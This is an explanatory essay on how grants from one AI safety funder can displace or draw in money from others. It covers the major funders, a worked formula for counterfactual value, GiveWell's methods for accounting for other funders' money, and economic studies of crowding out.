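# Funging and displacement between funders of AI safety research

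## What displacement between funders is, and who funds AI safety research

Displacement between funders happens when one funder's grant to a project leads another funder, who would have paid for it, to spend the money on something else. It can arise in any field where several donors choose from the same short list of projects, including AI safety research, which aims to keep advanced AI systems from causing catastrophic harm.

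Suppose two funders, A and B, have $100,000 each. Both are ready to pay for the same research project, which costs $100,000 and would do 10 units of good. The next-best project on both their lists also costs $100,000 but would do only 4 units. A pays for the first project. B sees that it is funded and pays for the next-best one instead.

A funded a project worth 10 units, but its grant added only 4. If A had not made the grant, B would have funded that project, and the next-best one, worth 4 units, would have gone unfunded. A's grant let B fund the next-best project instead, which raised the total from 10 units to 14.

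A grant's counterfactual value is the value of the world with the grant minus the value of the world without it. Displacement is the amount by which one funder reduces its giving to a grantee because another funder gave to that grantee. In the example, displacement is the full $100,000, but it can be partial. If B had still given the first project $70,000 because the team could use an extra researcher, displacement would have been $30,000. Freed money is the money the displaced funder no longer spends on the grantee and can use elsewhere.

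Displacement is informally called "funging", from "fungible". To funge against B is to free up B's money. Economists call this crowding out, and the opposite, where one gift draws others, crowding in. Leverage is the rise in other funders' giving to a grantee or programme that a grant causes. If A's grant had convinced B that the team was serious, and B had then added $50,000 for a second year, A could claim $50,000 of leverage. Leverage and displacement are both changes in other funders' giving, with opposite signs, so a funder who reports only leverage leaves out any giving that its grant displaced.

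Displacement also depends on the grantee's funding gap, or room for more funding, which is how much more money it could use well. The first project's gap is exactly $100,000, so A's grant closes it and leaves B nothing to fund there. If the gap were $200,000, both funders could have made their full grants. People usually assume that the freed money goes to the funder's marginal grant, the least valuable grant it still makes. For B that is the 4-unit project, but for a real funder, identifying the marginal grant is a judgement call.

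### Who pays, and who decides

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety research. Berger and Oehlsen recall in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it began working on AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists were in the field. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and it is on track for over $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. Individual grants have also grown. Resolution, a new alignment research organisation under Geoffrey Irving, received $160 million, and Redwood Research, a technical lab, is to receive more than $70 million over two years.

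Most of this money belongs to Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Coefficient Giving's staff investigate and recommend grants, but Good Ventures sometimes chooses not to fund opportunities they find, according to Coefficient's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). The staff also advise other donors, and in 2025 Coefficient directed over $200 million from them across all its causes, more than double the year before.

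In the table below, the figures for Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund come from the funders themselves. The rest come from *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), the broadest count for the other funders, though its compiler describes many of the numbers as best guesses from public information.

| Funder | Whose money | Who decides | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
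| Coefficient Giving | Mainly Good Ventures | Staff recommend, donors approve | $351M | over $1B |
| Longview Philanthropy | Major donors it advises, plus its own funds | Mostly the donors, on Longview's advice | over $60M | about $350M |
| OpenAI Foundation | Its stake in OpenAI | The foundation | $0 | about $250M |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Jaan Tallinn | Tallinn, guided by recommenders | $34M | $20–40M |
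| Schmidt Sciences | Eric and Wendy Schmidt | The foundation | $10M | $20M |

Some of these figures are uncertain. The compiler got Longview's 2026 figure by doubling the six-month rise in the total on Longview's website. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit with a large stake in OpenAI, counts biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI's effects on young people within the programme that covers model safety, so much of its $250 million may never reach safety research. Adding up the bulletin's rows, which also include several smaller funders and count some money twice, gives Coefficient Giving a little over 70% of the total in 2025 and about 55% in 2026. The 2025 share is much more reliable than the drop, which depends almost entirely on the Longview and OpenAI Foundation estimates.

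Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, gives through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which organises the evaluation but has no money of its own. SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes how twelve recommenders stated how much they valued further money to each applicant, and Tallinn stated how far he wanted to defer to each recommender. Software combined the two sets of judgements into grant amounts, which Tallinn could adjust. The grants totalled $34.33 million, of which about 86% went to AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. SFF (2026) expects $20–40 million for this year, but that also has to cover separate rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human enhancement, so the AI portion may not grow.

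Smaller funds pool gifts from many donors and let a few managers choose the grants. The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF), which former BlackRock portfolio manager JueYan Zhang founded in 2023, tries to fill time-sensitive gaps. It has raised $30 million over three years, according to the bulletin. The AI Risk Mitigation Fund (ARM Fund) planned to put about $2 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new platform on which funders split the cost of grants, according to Habryka's *Lightcone Commons* (2026). The newest fund, the Transformative AI Fund, led by Lowe Lundin, makes early-stage grants. It starts with roughly $0.9 million from the Long-Term Future Fund, which is closing, according to *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

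The Alignment Project, run by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, combines public and private money. It has £27 million and chose its first 60 grantees from more than 800 applications. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of the £27 million, and the other partners include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences and AISTOF. AI companies also support research through other channels. The AI Safety Fund holds over $10 million, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, and Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

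Current funding for AI safety research could look small within a few years. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a pledge worth $112 billion at the offering price, and the company matches its employees' gifts of shares, as KSL reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. If 1% of the founders' pledge went to AI safety research, it would provide about $1.1 billion, roughly what Coefficient Giving expects to commit to the field in 2026.

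None of that money is available yet. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders' pledges are voluntary and revocable, and the share price fell below the offering price within a week, according to Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*. Anthropic has also promised 5% of its shares to its own fund, but the fund's purpose, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, Musk outline duelling approaches to AI-era philanthropy*, is the "public good", which is much broader than safety research.

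The older money may also depend on AI companies. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and he and Tuna moved that stake into a nonprofit in 2025. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that both Moskovitz and Tallinn are heavily exposed to AI. If he's right, the funders' budgets will tend to rise and fall together, and in a crash a donor could not count on a second funder to provide $100,000.

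### What makes displacement likely here, and what limits it

Because one funder is this large, almost every other donor has a plausible Funder B. A well-regarded safety group that is $100,000 short has probably already talked to Coefficient Giving, so a donor who covers the shortfall may only be saving Good Ventures $100,000.

The funders' tastes also overlap. Coefficient Giving lists the think tank RAND and the training programme MATS among its examples of past grantees, and SFF recommended about $1 million for RAND and $289,000 for MATS in its 2025 round. This overlap shows that the funders are often looking at the same organisations, as A and B are in the example. It doesn't prove displacement, since a big organisation can have a funding gap large enough for both funders.

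Displacement also requires B to know that A has paid. Otherwise both may fund the same budget, leaving the grantee with more money than it planned for. Funders increasingly see each other's applications. Almost all applications to the Long-Term Future Fund have gone into Lightcone Commons, with the applicants' consent, and the platform has also imported live applications from the grant site Manifund. Survival and Flourishing Fund tells applicants that it may pass their applications to other funders. This sharing spares applicants paperwork and makes it easier for funders to split the cost of a project, but it also makes it easier for them to notice when another funder is about to pay.

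Growing budgets reduce displacement, at least for now. Coefficient Giving has been urging its strongest grantees to plan for more computing power and higher salaries, partly so that they can make good use of money from a possible wave of new donors. A grantee with a larger funding gap can use a second gift in addition to the first. But larger budgets can also leave less room for other donors if the dominant funder covers the whole budget itself.

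Freed money may not move quickly, either. In the example, B had a next-best project vetted and ready, but a real funder with overloaded staff might leave the $100,000 unspent for some time. Coefficient Giving says staff time is its main constraint.

A donor's grant displaces no money from another funder if that funder would never have made the grant. Good Ventures has exclusions, and Coefficient Giving gives the example of some conservative groups that might do useful work on AI policy. Exclusions can change, so a donor relying on one needs to know that it still holds. Displacement can also be low when the other funder is slow. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to act on its view that advances in AI were raising the returns to technical safety work, and says it is glad that AISTOF was already funding some of it. During that delay, AISTOF's grants in that area probably displaced little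 of Good Ventures' money.

Some grantees need money from a particular kind of source, so money from other sources can't replace it. This is clearest for policy groups. A right-of-centre group gains from having visibly right-of-centre funders, and a group working on European policy gains from having European ones. *Open Thread 451* on the blog Astral Codex Ten points out that although billionaires have "most of the obvious things covered", some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't take certain institutional money at all and depend on small donors. METR, which tests AI companies' models for dangerous capabilities, says it refuses funding from those companies but accepts free use of their models. This detail comes from Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*, which otherwise relays allegations Protos had not checked. Other grantees want only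 a minority of their budget to come from Good Ventures, so an outside gift can bring in more of Good Ventures' money, which is leverage rather than displacement.

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that it could typically point outside donors to opportunities 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding. A gift that only freed up Good Ventures' money would be about as cost-effective as that marginal funding, so the claim implies that the recommended gifts mostly avoid displacement or bring in other money. Coefficient Giving made the claim in an appeal for new donors and gave reasons for it, but published no calculation. Its AI safety commitments have nearly tripled since then, so the estimate may no longer hold.

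## Calculating what a grant is worth when it changes another funder's giving

The value of a grant that changes another funder's giving depends on three numbers. Let v be the value of a dollar to the grantee, and w the value of a dollar in the other funder's alternative use, which is usually its marginal grant. Let r be the change in the other funder's giving to the grantee for each dollar the donor gives, which is negative for displacement and positive for leverage.

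Suppose A gives the grantee $1. The grantee gains A's dollar plus the change in B's giving. That comes to 1 + r dollars, which do v(1 + r) of good. B has r dollars less for its alternative, where they would have done r·w of good. So A's dollar is worth:

v(1 + r) − r·w

When B cuts its giving, r is negative, and B has more money for its alternative rather than less. Let d be the share of A's dollar that B withdraws, so that r = −d. The formula becomes:

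(1 − d)v + d·w

This is an average of v and w, weighted by the amount of displacement. Another way to write the general formula is v + r(v − w), which shows that B's reaction matters only if v and w differ. If a dollar does as much good in B's alternative as at the grantee, A can ignore displacement.

In the running example, v is 10 and w is 4, both per $100,000.

| How B reacts to A's $100,000 | Calculation | Value of A's grant |
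|---|---|---|
| B's giving doesn't change | 1 × 10 | 10 |
| B gives $50,000 less | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 | 7 |
| B gives $100,000 less | 0 × 10 + 1 × 4 | 4 |
| 20% chance that B gives $100,000 less | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 | 8.8 |
| B gives $50,000 more | 1.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 4 | 13 |

Where the grantee ends up with more than $100,000, the table assumes that the extra money does as much good per dollar as the first $100,000, which often isn't true. In the earlier case, B still gives $70,000 because the team could use an extra researcher. B would have paid for the project anyway, so A's grant adds only the researcher at the grantee. If the researcher is worth 5 units per $100,000, A's grant is worth 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 4 = 4.7 units. Using the project's value of 10 would give 8.2, which is far too high.

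The 20% row multiplies the chance of displacement by its size. This shortcut fails if B is more likely to fund the project when it is good. Suppose the project is equally likely to be worth 15 or 5. B would find out which, and would pay only if it is worth 15. The project is worth 10 on average and the chance of displacement is 50%, so the shortcut gives 7 as the value of A's grant. But if the project is worth 15, B would have paid for it, and A's grant is worth only 4. If the project is worth 5, B would not have paid, and A's grant is worth the full 5. The grant is therefore worth 4.5 on average.

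Displacement can also change which grant A should make. If A knows of a project worth 6 units that B would never fund, A should choose it over the 10-unit project once displacement passes two-thirds.

### When the freed money does more good, no good, or harm

A has to measure both v and w by its own values. B presumably prefers the first project to its alternative, but A may disagree.

Suppose A thinks B's alternative is worth 12 units, perhaps because B has found a project that A lacks the contacts or expertise to fund. Full displacement then raises the value of A's grant from 10 units to 12. If the grant instead draws an extra $50,000 from B into the first project, this leverage lowers its value from 10 units to 9.

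If A sees no value in B's alternative, or B never spends the freed money, w is zero. A's grant is then worth 5 units with half displacement and nothing with full displacement.

A might even think that B's alternative is harmful because it would do more to speed up dangerous AI capabilities than to make AI safe. If w is −4, A's grant does 4 units of harm under full displacement and breaks even when displacement is about 71%. Leverage becomes more attractive because it takes money away from the harmful project. Drawing in $50,000 from B would make A's grant worth 17 units.

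### How GiveWell came to count other funders' money

GiveWell, a nonprofit that recommends grants in global health, has tried several ways of accounting for other funders' money. *Leverage in charity* (2011) describes GiveWell's policy at the time, which was to count every expense, whoever paid it. The Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI), which treats people for parasitic worms, had received donated drugs and told donors that their gifts were leveraged because the drugs were essentially free. GiveWell counted the drugs as a cost, at the price the drug donor could have sold them for.

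GiveWell distrusted leverage claims because every funder of a project can make one about the others. Donors who pay the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative (SCI) to deliver donated drugs can count the drugs as leverage, while the drug donor can count the delivery. A charity could even ask 50 million people for $1 each, on condition that all the others give, and tell each of them that their dollar had 50 million to one leverage. GiveWell also argued that the higher the claimed leverage, the more likely it is that the other funder is the one with the leverage, since a funder who pays $9 for every $1 from someone else might well have paid the last dollar too.

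The value of A's grant depends heavily on what B would have done without it. Suppose v is 10 and w is 4, and B gives its $9 only because A gives $1. Then r is 9, and A's money is worth 10 × 10 − 9 × 4 = 64 units per $100,000. If B would have paid the whole $10, r is −1 and A's money is worth 4 units per $100,000. If A thinks there's a 10% chance that the leverage is real and a 90% chance that B would have paid for everything, A's money is worth 10 on average, the same as a grant with no leverage.

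Over the next few years GiveWell added corrections where it thought they mattered. For instance, it discounted the time teachers spent handing out deworming tablets by 50%, and it marked down charities that might be crowding out other funders. By the end of 2016 these corrections were hard to find and check, and some were hidden in its estimates of cost per treatment. At the end of 2017 GiveWell replaced them with explicit estimates for every charity it recommended, as it explained in a 2018 blog post.

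The post compares the old and new methods with an invented example. A charity spends $5,000 on magic pills, which leads a government to spend $5,000 on distributing them, and the pills save 1,000 lives. The government would otherwise have saved 250 lives with its $5,000.

- Under its 2011 method, GiveWell would divide the full $10,000 by 1,000 lives and get $10 per life.
- Under its 2014–2016 method, it would count only half of the government's money, because the government's alternative was half as effective, and get $7.50 per life.
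- Under its new method, it counts only the charity's $5,000 and subtracts the 250 lives from the 1,000, which gives about $6.67 per life.

The new method is the formula above with r = 1. The pills save 0.1 lives per dollar of total spending and the government's alternative saves 0.05, so the charity's dollar is worth 0.1 × 2 − 0.05 = 0.15 lives, or $6.67 per life.

The new method changed some of GiveWell's results a lot. The table compares several charities' cost-effectiveness under this method with what it would have been if GiveWell had counted all costs equally.

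| Charity | Change | GiveWell's main reason |
|---|---|---|
| SCI (deworming) | 2x | Governments and drug companies bear about 60% of the costs and would mostly have used those resources less well |
| Sightsavers (deworming) | 1.6x | The same, for about 50% of the costs |
| Helen Keller International (vitamin A) | 1.1x | The same, for about 25% of the costs, borne by governments |
| GiveDirectly (cash transfers) | 1x | No leverage, and crowding out is unlikely |
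| Malaria Consortium (malaria medicine) | 0.98x | Crowding out is possible but unlikely |
| Against Malaria Foundation (bednets) | 0.8x | Other funders cover some of the distributions it turns down |

GiveWell had already been correcting for some of this, so SCI looked only 1.2 times as cost-effective as it had under the 2014–2016 method.

GiveDirectly's 1x is also a judgement. A critic of GiveWell's 2022 model pointed out that GiveDirectly was the only charity without an adjustment. GiveWell replied that it didn't think governments were paying part of the costs or that anyone else was likely to replace its funding, which amounts to judging that r was about zero.

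GiveWell said in 2018 that its estimates of how its charities affect other funders' spending relied on more guesswork than most of its analysis. It guessed that there was a 60% chance that someone else would pay for the Against Malaria Foundation's marginal bednet distribution if the foundation didn't, and a 30% chance for Malaria Consortium's medicine programme. It valued the government spending that its charities might draw in at about 75% of the value of GiveDirectly's cash transfers, a figure it called very rough.

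### A worked case from Burkina Faso

Malaria Consortium gives young children monthly courses of antimalarial medicine during the rainy months, when malaria peaks. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) sets out the whole calculation for Burkina Faso. Its "unit of value" is the value of doubling one person's consumption for a year.

GiveWell estimates that v, the value of each dollar Malaria Consortium spends, is 0.105 units. GiveWell thinks that without its grant, there is a 50% chance that nobody would pay, and a 50% chance that one or both of the two largest malaria funders would. These are the Global Fund, an international fund for AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria, and the US President's Malaria Initiative (PMI). If they would have paid, GiveWell's grant only frees up their money for other programmes, which GiveWell values at 0.015 units per dollar. The formula gives 0.5 ×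 0.105 + 0.5 × 0.015 = 0.06 units per dollar, 43% less than v.

The adjustment for leverage reduces the total by only 0.3%. For each $1 million that Malaria Consortium spends, the government contributes about $118,000 in staff time and other resources. GiveWell leaves that contribution out of the cost, so its figure of 0.105 already includes the benefit. GiveWell estimates that the government would otherwise have done about 600 units of good with those resources. It subtracts only 300, because in half the cases another funder would have stepped in and the government would have contributed anyway. Even after this subtraction, the programme looks better than it would if GiveWell counted the government's contribution as a cost.

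To estimate the value of the Global Fund's alternative, GiveWell looked at how the Global Fund had reallocated unused money between 2017 and 2019, and estimated the value of each type of programme that the freed money might go to. The weakest type of malaria programme came out at 0.5 times the value of cash transfers and the best at 13.6 times, with HIV and tuberculosis programmes in between. The weighted average was 4.6 times cash, about a seventh of the value of the malaria medicine. This work was much less thorough than GiveWell's analysis of the medicine.

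The 50% chance is a guess based on mixed evidence. Other funders seemed likely to fill a gap, because the programme had been fully funded since at least 2019 and the Global Fund had once moved money to support it. But the Global Fund's malaria budget had levelled off while the need was growing. GiveWell's range for the reduction is 23% to 64%, which leaves the programme 11 to 24 times as cost-effective as cash transfers.

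A grant's value also depends heavily on where it is spent. In *The fungibility question*, a 2024 blog post, GiveWell puts the chance that one of the two big malaria funders would replace its money at 20% in Sokoto State, Nigeria, and 65% in Togo. GiveWell considers this difference an important reason the programme is about 30 times as cost-effective as cash in Sokoto but only about 11 times in Togo. At the time, its bar for top charities was 8 times cash, so Togo wasn't far above it.

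When a reader asked what evidence, if any, such percentages are based on, Chandler Brotak answered for GiveWell that they are "necessarily subjective guesses". GiveWell gives a single number because it has to decide whether to make the grant. It has occasionally checked whether other funders paid for programmes it turned down, and hopes to do so more often.

An AI safety donor has nothing like GiveWell's evidence on v, and nobody can say how many units of good an interpretability project does. But a donor needs only d and the ratio of w to v to calculate what fraction of a grant's value is lost to displacement. If B's next grant seems about 40% as good as the project, and there's a 50% chance that B would have paid for the project, the grant keeps 70% of its value. Both inputs are guesses, but a donor can ask B about them.

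### What GiveWell does now

GiveWell counts the risk of displacement among its reasons for or against a grant. *Malaria Consortium — SMC Expansion in Chad* (GiveWell, 2025) lists the low risk of crowding out other funders as one reason for the expansion. In Mozambique, GiveWell (2025) saw a moderately high risk of crowding out the Global Fund, because the province GiveWell was funding was the country's highest priority for the malaria medicine. The problem with the shortcut described earlier is that the features that make a project attractive to A also make it attractive to B.

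Cuts in US aid made other funders harder to predict. Alex Bowles of GiveWell (2025) described a substantial risk of missing urgent gaps or filling ones that another funder would eventually have filled. In April 2025, after the US government froze its funding, GiveWell recommended about $3.2 million to prepare malaria campaigns in six countries where PMI had been due to pay. Part of the money was in recoverable grants, which a funder may be able to get back. US funding resumed in time for the campaigns in every country except Cameroon, according to GiveWell's *Short-Term SMC Campaign Gaps in Guinea, Mali, Cameroon, Côte d'Ivoire, Togo, and Benin* (2025). A donor who can recover the money if B returns loses much less to displacement.

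Donations can also displace GiveWell's own funding. In a guide to its impact estimates that it still updates, GiveWell (2021) imagines having $15 million to allocate. Its best option is a $5 million vitamin A programme, and its next best is a $20 million bednet programme. If a donor gives $50 directly to the vitamin A programme, GiveWell gives that programme $50 less and spends the money on bednets instead. Displacement is complete, so the donor's $50 is worth the same as $50 spent on bednets. For this reason, GiveWell publishes the impact of its grants rather than of individual donations.

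A grantee can also redirect its own money when it receives a grant. GiveWell lowers its estimate of Malaria Consortium's results by 5% because GiveWell's grants may free some of the charity's own money and fundraising effort for other work. It keeps this deduction small because Malaria Consortium has little unrestricted money compared with the size of the programme. A donor who restricts a gift to one project at an AI safety organisation with large unrestricted reserves should expect a larger shift of the organisation's own resources to other work.

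The value of freed money also changes over time. GiveWell lowered its bar from 8 to 6 times as cost-effective as cash transfers in 2026, according to Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell's Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026). A gift that frees a dollar of GiveWell's money at the margin therefore buys about a quarter less than before. Coefficient Giving halved its own bar for global health because it expects to have much more money available. Its AI safety budget is also growing quickly, and if it has to accept weaker projects to spend that budget, w will fall there too.

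GiveWell's model covers only the short term. If GiveWell's grants lead other funders to assume that it will always pay, they may stop budgeting for the programme, and a calculation of who would replace this year's grant would not include that effect.

### Common errors

**Treating displaced money as lost** sets w to zero. In the running example, this makes A's grant appear worthless under full displacement, when it is worth 4. In the comments on GiveWell's 2024 post, Ben Millwood asked whether GiveWell did this when there was a 20% chance that someone else would pay. Brotak replied that it didn't, and that GiveWell's models include a value for the money it crowds out.

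At 20%, counting the freed money makes little difference. With GiveWell's figures for Burkina Faso, a dollar would be worth 0.084 units if freed money were worth nothing and 0.087 units if it were worth 0.015. At 65%, as in Togo, counting the freed money would raise the value by more than a quarter. Millwood also pointed out that ignoring the freed money matters more if the other funder specialises in the same problem, since its marginal project may be nearly as good as its best one. That is a reasonable worry in AI safety, where the largest funders have similar tastes.

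If B is a sensible funder, it funds its best options first, so the money that A's grant frees up goes to something worse. A would be mistaken to assume that this money does as much good as A's own grant because B is sensible. That assumption sets w equal to v, which makes the grant worth 10 however much displacement there is.

Displacement can also be partial. *Giving Multipliers* (Flynn-Do, 2022), a report for the donor network Founders Pledge, models effectiveness-minded funders as one agent with a shared budget. In that model, an outside gift to anything the group would have funded is worth only as much as a gift to the best project still without funding. Flynn-Do calls this a large simplification. Real funders disagree about which projects are good, some don't want to pay for an organisation's whole budget, and others don't notice when someone else has paid.

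It is a mistake to ignore who receives the freed money, because two grants with the same amount of displacement can have very different values. Brotak gave GiveWell's estimates for two global health funders: a dollar that GiveWell frees at the Global Fund is worth 0.015 units, but a dollar freed at Gavi, which pays for vaccines, is worth only 0.007. The figure for Gavi is lower because Gavi has usually been good at raising money. If it needs less, it may raise less, and the benefit then goes to whatever Gavi's donors do with their money. An AI safety donor should ask whether the freed money stays with a foundation's safety team or goes back to the foundation's other causes.

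A funder overstates its grant's value if it counts the money the grant draws in but ignores the good that money would have done elsewhere. If A's grant draws $50,000 from B, the grantee produces 15 units of good with $150,000. B's money would have done 2 units of good elsewhere, so A's grant is worth 13. The same subtraction applies to money that a matching offer brings in. Flynn-Do's report generously assumes that money fundraising groups bring in from outside the effectiveness-minded community would otherwise have done almost no good, and it lists this assumption among the model's limitations.

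Abraham Rowe (2025) argues in *The overall cost-effectiveness of an intervention often matters less than the counterfactual* that the value of redirecting money depends on what it would otherwise have funded. An adviser who moves $1 million from a project worth 95 units per dollar to one worth 105 adds 10 million units. Moving $1 million from something useless to a project worth 10 units per dollar adds the same amount, though 10 units per dollar looks far less impressive than 105. Rethink Priorities' *A Model Estimating the Value of Research Influencing Funders* reaches a similar conclusion. For AI safety, this means that $1 million from a foundation that has never funded the field could add more value than $1 million from Good Ventures, even if it goes to a somewhat weaker project.

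Money from new donors is harder to raise. Caroline Mills, who has worked in fundraising for a decade, commented on Rowe's post that people with no existing interest in a cause are very unlikely to support it, and that winning new donors can take years. An adviser might move ten times as much money by talking to donors who already care about AI safety. But if the gain from each of those dollars is less than a tenth of the gain from a new donor's dollar, approaching new donors is still the better use of the adviser's time.

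## How much displacement has been measured

GiveWell mostly guesses how much displacement its grants cause. Economists have worked out how much to expect under simple assumptions. They have also tried to measure it, mainly for charities that receive government grants.

### When other donors offset a gift in full

The theoretical benchmark is a result called neutrality. If several donors give to the same cause, moving a little money from one donor to another doesn't change the total the cause receives. The economist Peter Warr proved this in 1983, and *On the private provision of public goods* (Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, 1986) extended it.

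Suppose A and B each have $100,000 to divide between a research group and their other work. Unlike the project in the running example, this group can use any amount. Each funder wants the group's total income, whoever provides it, to be half of what that funder spends on its other work. If each gives $20,000, the group gets $40,000 and each funder has $80,000 left for its other work, so neither wants to change its grant.

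B can treat A's gift as part of its own budget. B's $100,000 plus A's $20,000 makes $120,000. B wants the group to get a third of that, $40,000, so it adds $20,000 to A's gift.

If $10,000 moves from A to B, A cuts its gift to $10,000 and B raises its gift to $30,000. B has $110,000 of its own plus A's $10,000, which is still $120,000, so B still wants the group to have $40,000. A has $90,000 plus B's $30,000, so it wants the same. The group still gets $40,000, and each funder still spends $80,000 on other work.

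A tax-funded grant doesn't increase the group's total funding either. If a government takes $10,000 from each funder and gives the group $20,000, each funder gives $10,000 less. *Public Goods Voluntary Provision* (2017), a set of lecture notes, extends this result to subsidies for giving, and adds that government money increases the total only once it has replaced all private giving. In this example, the government would have to give the group more than $40,000.

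Even so, other donors may offset only part of a gift. If A gives $10,000 more, B has $130,000 to work with and wants the group to have a third of it. B therefore cuts its gift by about $6,700, so displacement is two-thirds. Displacement would be complete if B wanted the group to have exactly $40,000 however much money was available, as with the fixed budget in the running example.

Displacement also rises with the number of funders who react. If an outside donor gives the group $10,000 and both A and B adjust, they withdraw a total of $8,000. Ten such funders would withdraw a total of about $9,500.

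These results assume that each funder cares only about how much the group gets and how much is left for other work, not about who gave the money. They also assume that each funder knows what the others are giving and gives enough to be able to cut back. Barbieri and Malueg drop the assumption that donors know each other's incomes, and find that crowding out can then be less than, equal to or more than one-for-one.

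### Why donors might offset less

James Andreoni argued in 1988 that real donors don't behave as they would if they cared only about the total given. He proposed that people also get a "warm glow" from giving, as Andreoni and Payne (2011) recall in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?* A donor with a warm glow doesn't see someone else's dollar as a perfect substitute for its own, so it cuts its gift by less when others give more. If B thinks A's dollars to the group are only half as good as its own, B cuts its gift by about $3,300 in response to A's extra $10,000, instead of $6,700.

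A foundation may want credit for the research or a say in what the group works on, which would reduce displacement just as warm glow does among individual donors. Still, the large AI safety funders try to put money where it adds most. They are therefore more like the donors in Warr's theory than someone who gives to a local food bank out of habit is, and displacement between them could be higher than among ordinary donors.

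### Government grants to American charities

Most early studies found little crowding out, and some found that government grants drew in donations. Simple comparisons can hide crowding out, because events such as hurricanes lead both governments and private donors to give more. In 1998 Payne found no crowding out with a simple comparison, but about 50% after correcting for this problem.

Andreoni and Payne used tax returns from 8,062 charities between 1985 and 2002, in fields such as housing, food and human services. To isolate changes in government grants that were unrelated to local need or a charity's popularity, they used the seniority of each state's members of Congress, which affects how much federal money reaches charities there. This correction changed the estimated effect of every $1,000 of grants from a rise in donations of about $25 to a fall of $757.

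Donors hardly reacted to the grants themselves, giving about $40 more in direct response to a $1,000 grant. But the average charity spent $141 less on fundraising after a grant of that size. Each dollar of fundraising brought in about $5.64, so this cut cost the charity roughly $800 in donations. Since the charity also saved the $141, it ended up about $385 better off.

The total is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about $180 to $1,340 per $1,000. Leaving out crime and legal charities lowers the estimate to $548, while adding environmental charities raises it to $1,262. The method also relies on an odd pattern, in which greater seniority in Congress went with smaller grants. But in every version that Andreoni and Payne report, lower fundraising explains most of the fall in donations.

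A small AI safety group has a handful of professional funders rather than thousands of donors on a mailing list, and those funders are more likely to notice a new grant.

However, the effect on fundraising could carry over. A research lead who has just received a year's budget may not spend two weeks applying to the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The fund then gives the group nothing, although it never decided to withdraw and may not know about the grant. A donor who asks only whether other funders would react to its grant would miss this displacement.

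Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new donations. An AI safety donor could ask a grantee to keep applying to other funders. This makes sense only if the grantee would use the extra money better than the groups those funders would otherwise support, and if the applications don't take too much time away from research.

### Lottery grants to British charities

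*Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) comes closer to the question a donor to a small group faces, which is whether someone else would have paid. It covers 5,071 applications from charities in England and Wales to a grant programme funded by the UK National Lottery, with decisions made between 2002 and early 2006. About 61% of applications succeeded, and the median grant was about £139,000.

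The charities that the programme turned down show what happens without a grant. Their incomes fell behind those of the successful applicants, so other funders did not fully replace the lottery's money. On average, a grant raised a charity's total income by just over 20% in the years after the decision.

Andreoni and colleagues found no sign in the charities' incomes before the decision that the committees had picked charities that were about to grow anyway. They also looked separately at two sets of close calls. The first contains applications with scores in a range where the same committee meeting accepted some and rejected others. The second contains weaker applications that succeeded and stronger ones that failed, often because they faced different amounts of competition at their meetings.

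The table shows how much a charity's total income, including the grant, rose for every £1 of grant. A figure of £1 means no displacement, and a lower figure means the charity lost some other income.

| Charity's annual income | Applications compared | Over three years | Over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| £10,000–£100,000 | All | £0.88 | £1.01 |
| £10,000–£100,000 | Close calls within a meeting | £0.87 | £0.97 |
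| £10,000–£100,000 | Close calls across meetings | £0.80 | £1.03 |
| £100,000–£1 million | All | £0.93 | £1.64 |
| £100,000–£1 million | Close calls within a meeting | £0.48 | £1.11 |
| £100,000–£1 million | Close calls across meetings | £0.78 | £1.50 |

For the smaller charities, none of these figures differs from £1 by more than chance could explain. The five-year figure of £1.01 is consistent with anything from about 30% displacement to about 30% leverage. The results for medium-sized charities are harder to interpret. Among close calls within a meeting, these charities seem to have lost about half of each pound over three years and then made up for it in the next two. The £1.64 figure is weak evidence that grants drew in other money.

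For charities with incomes above £1 million, Andreoni and colleagues found no clear effect of grants on income. This doesn't show that displacement was complete, because the median grant to the largest charities was less than 1% of annual income, so its effect would be hard to detect even if it displaced nothing.

Grants may also have helped charities survive. After adjusting for differences between applicants, charities that won grants were about 27% less likely than rejected applicants to stop reporting income, a sign that a charity may have closed. This matters for displacement because another funder can't support a group next year if it has shut down.

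One likely reason for the low displacement is that these grants usually paid for new, separate activities, such as a volunteer bureau, for which the charity might not have sought other money. By the same logic, a grant that lets an AI safety group start a new line of research should displace less other funding than a grant towards salaries the group already pays.

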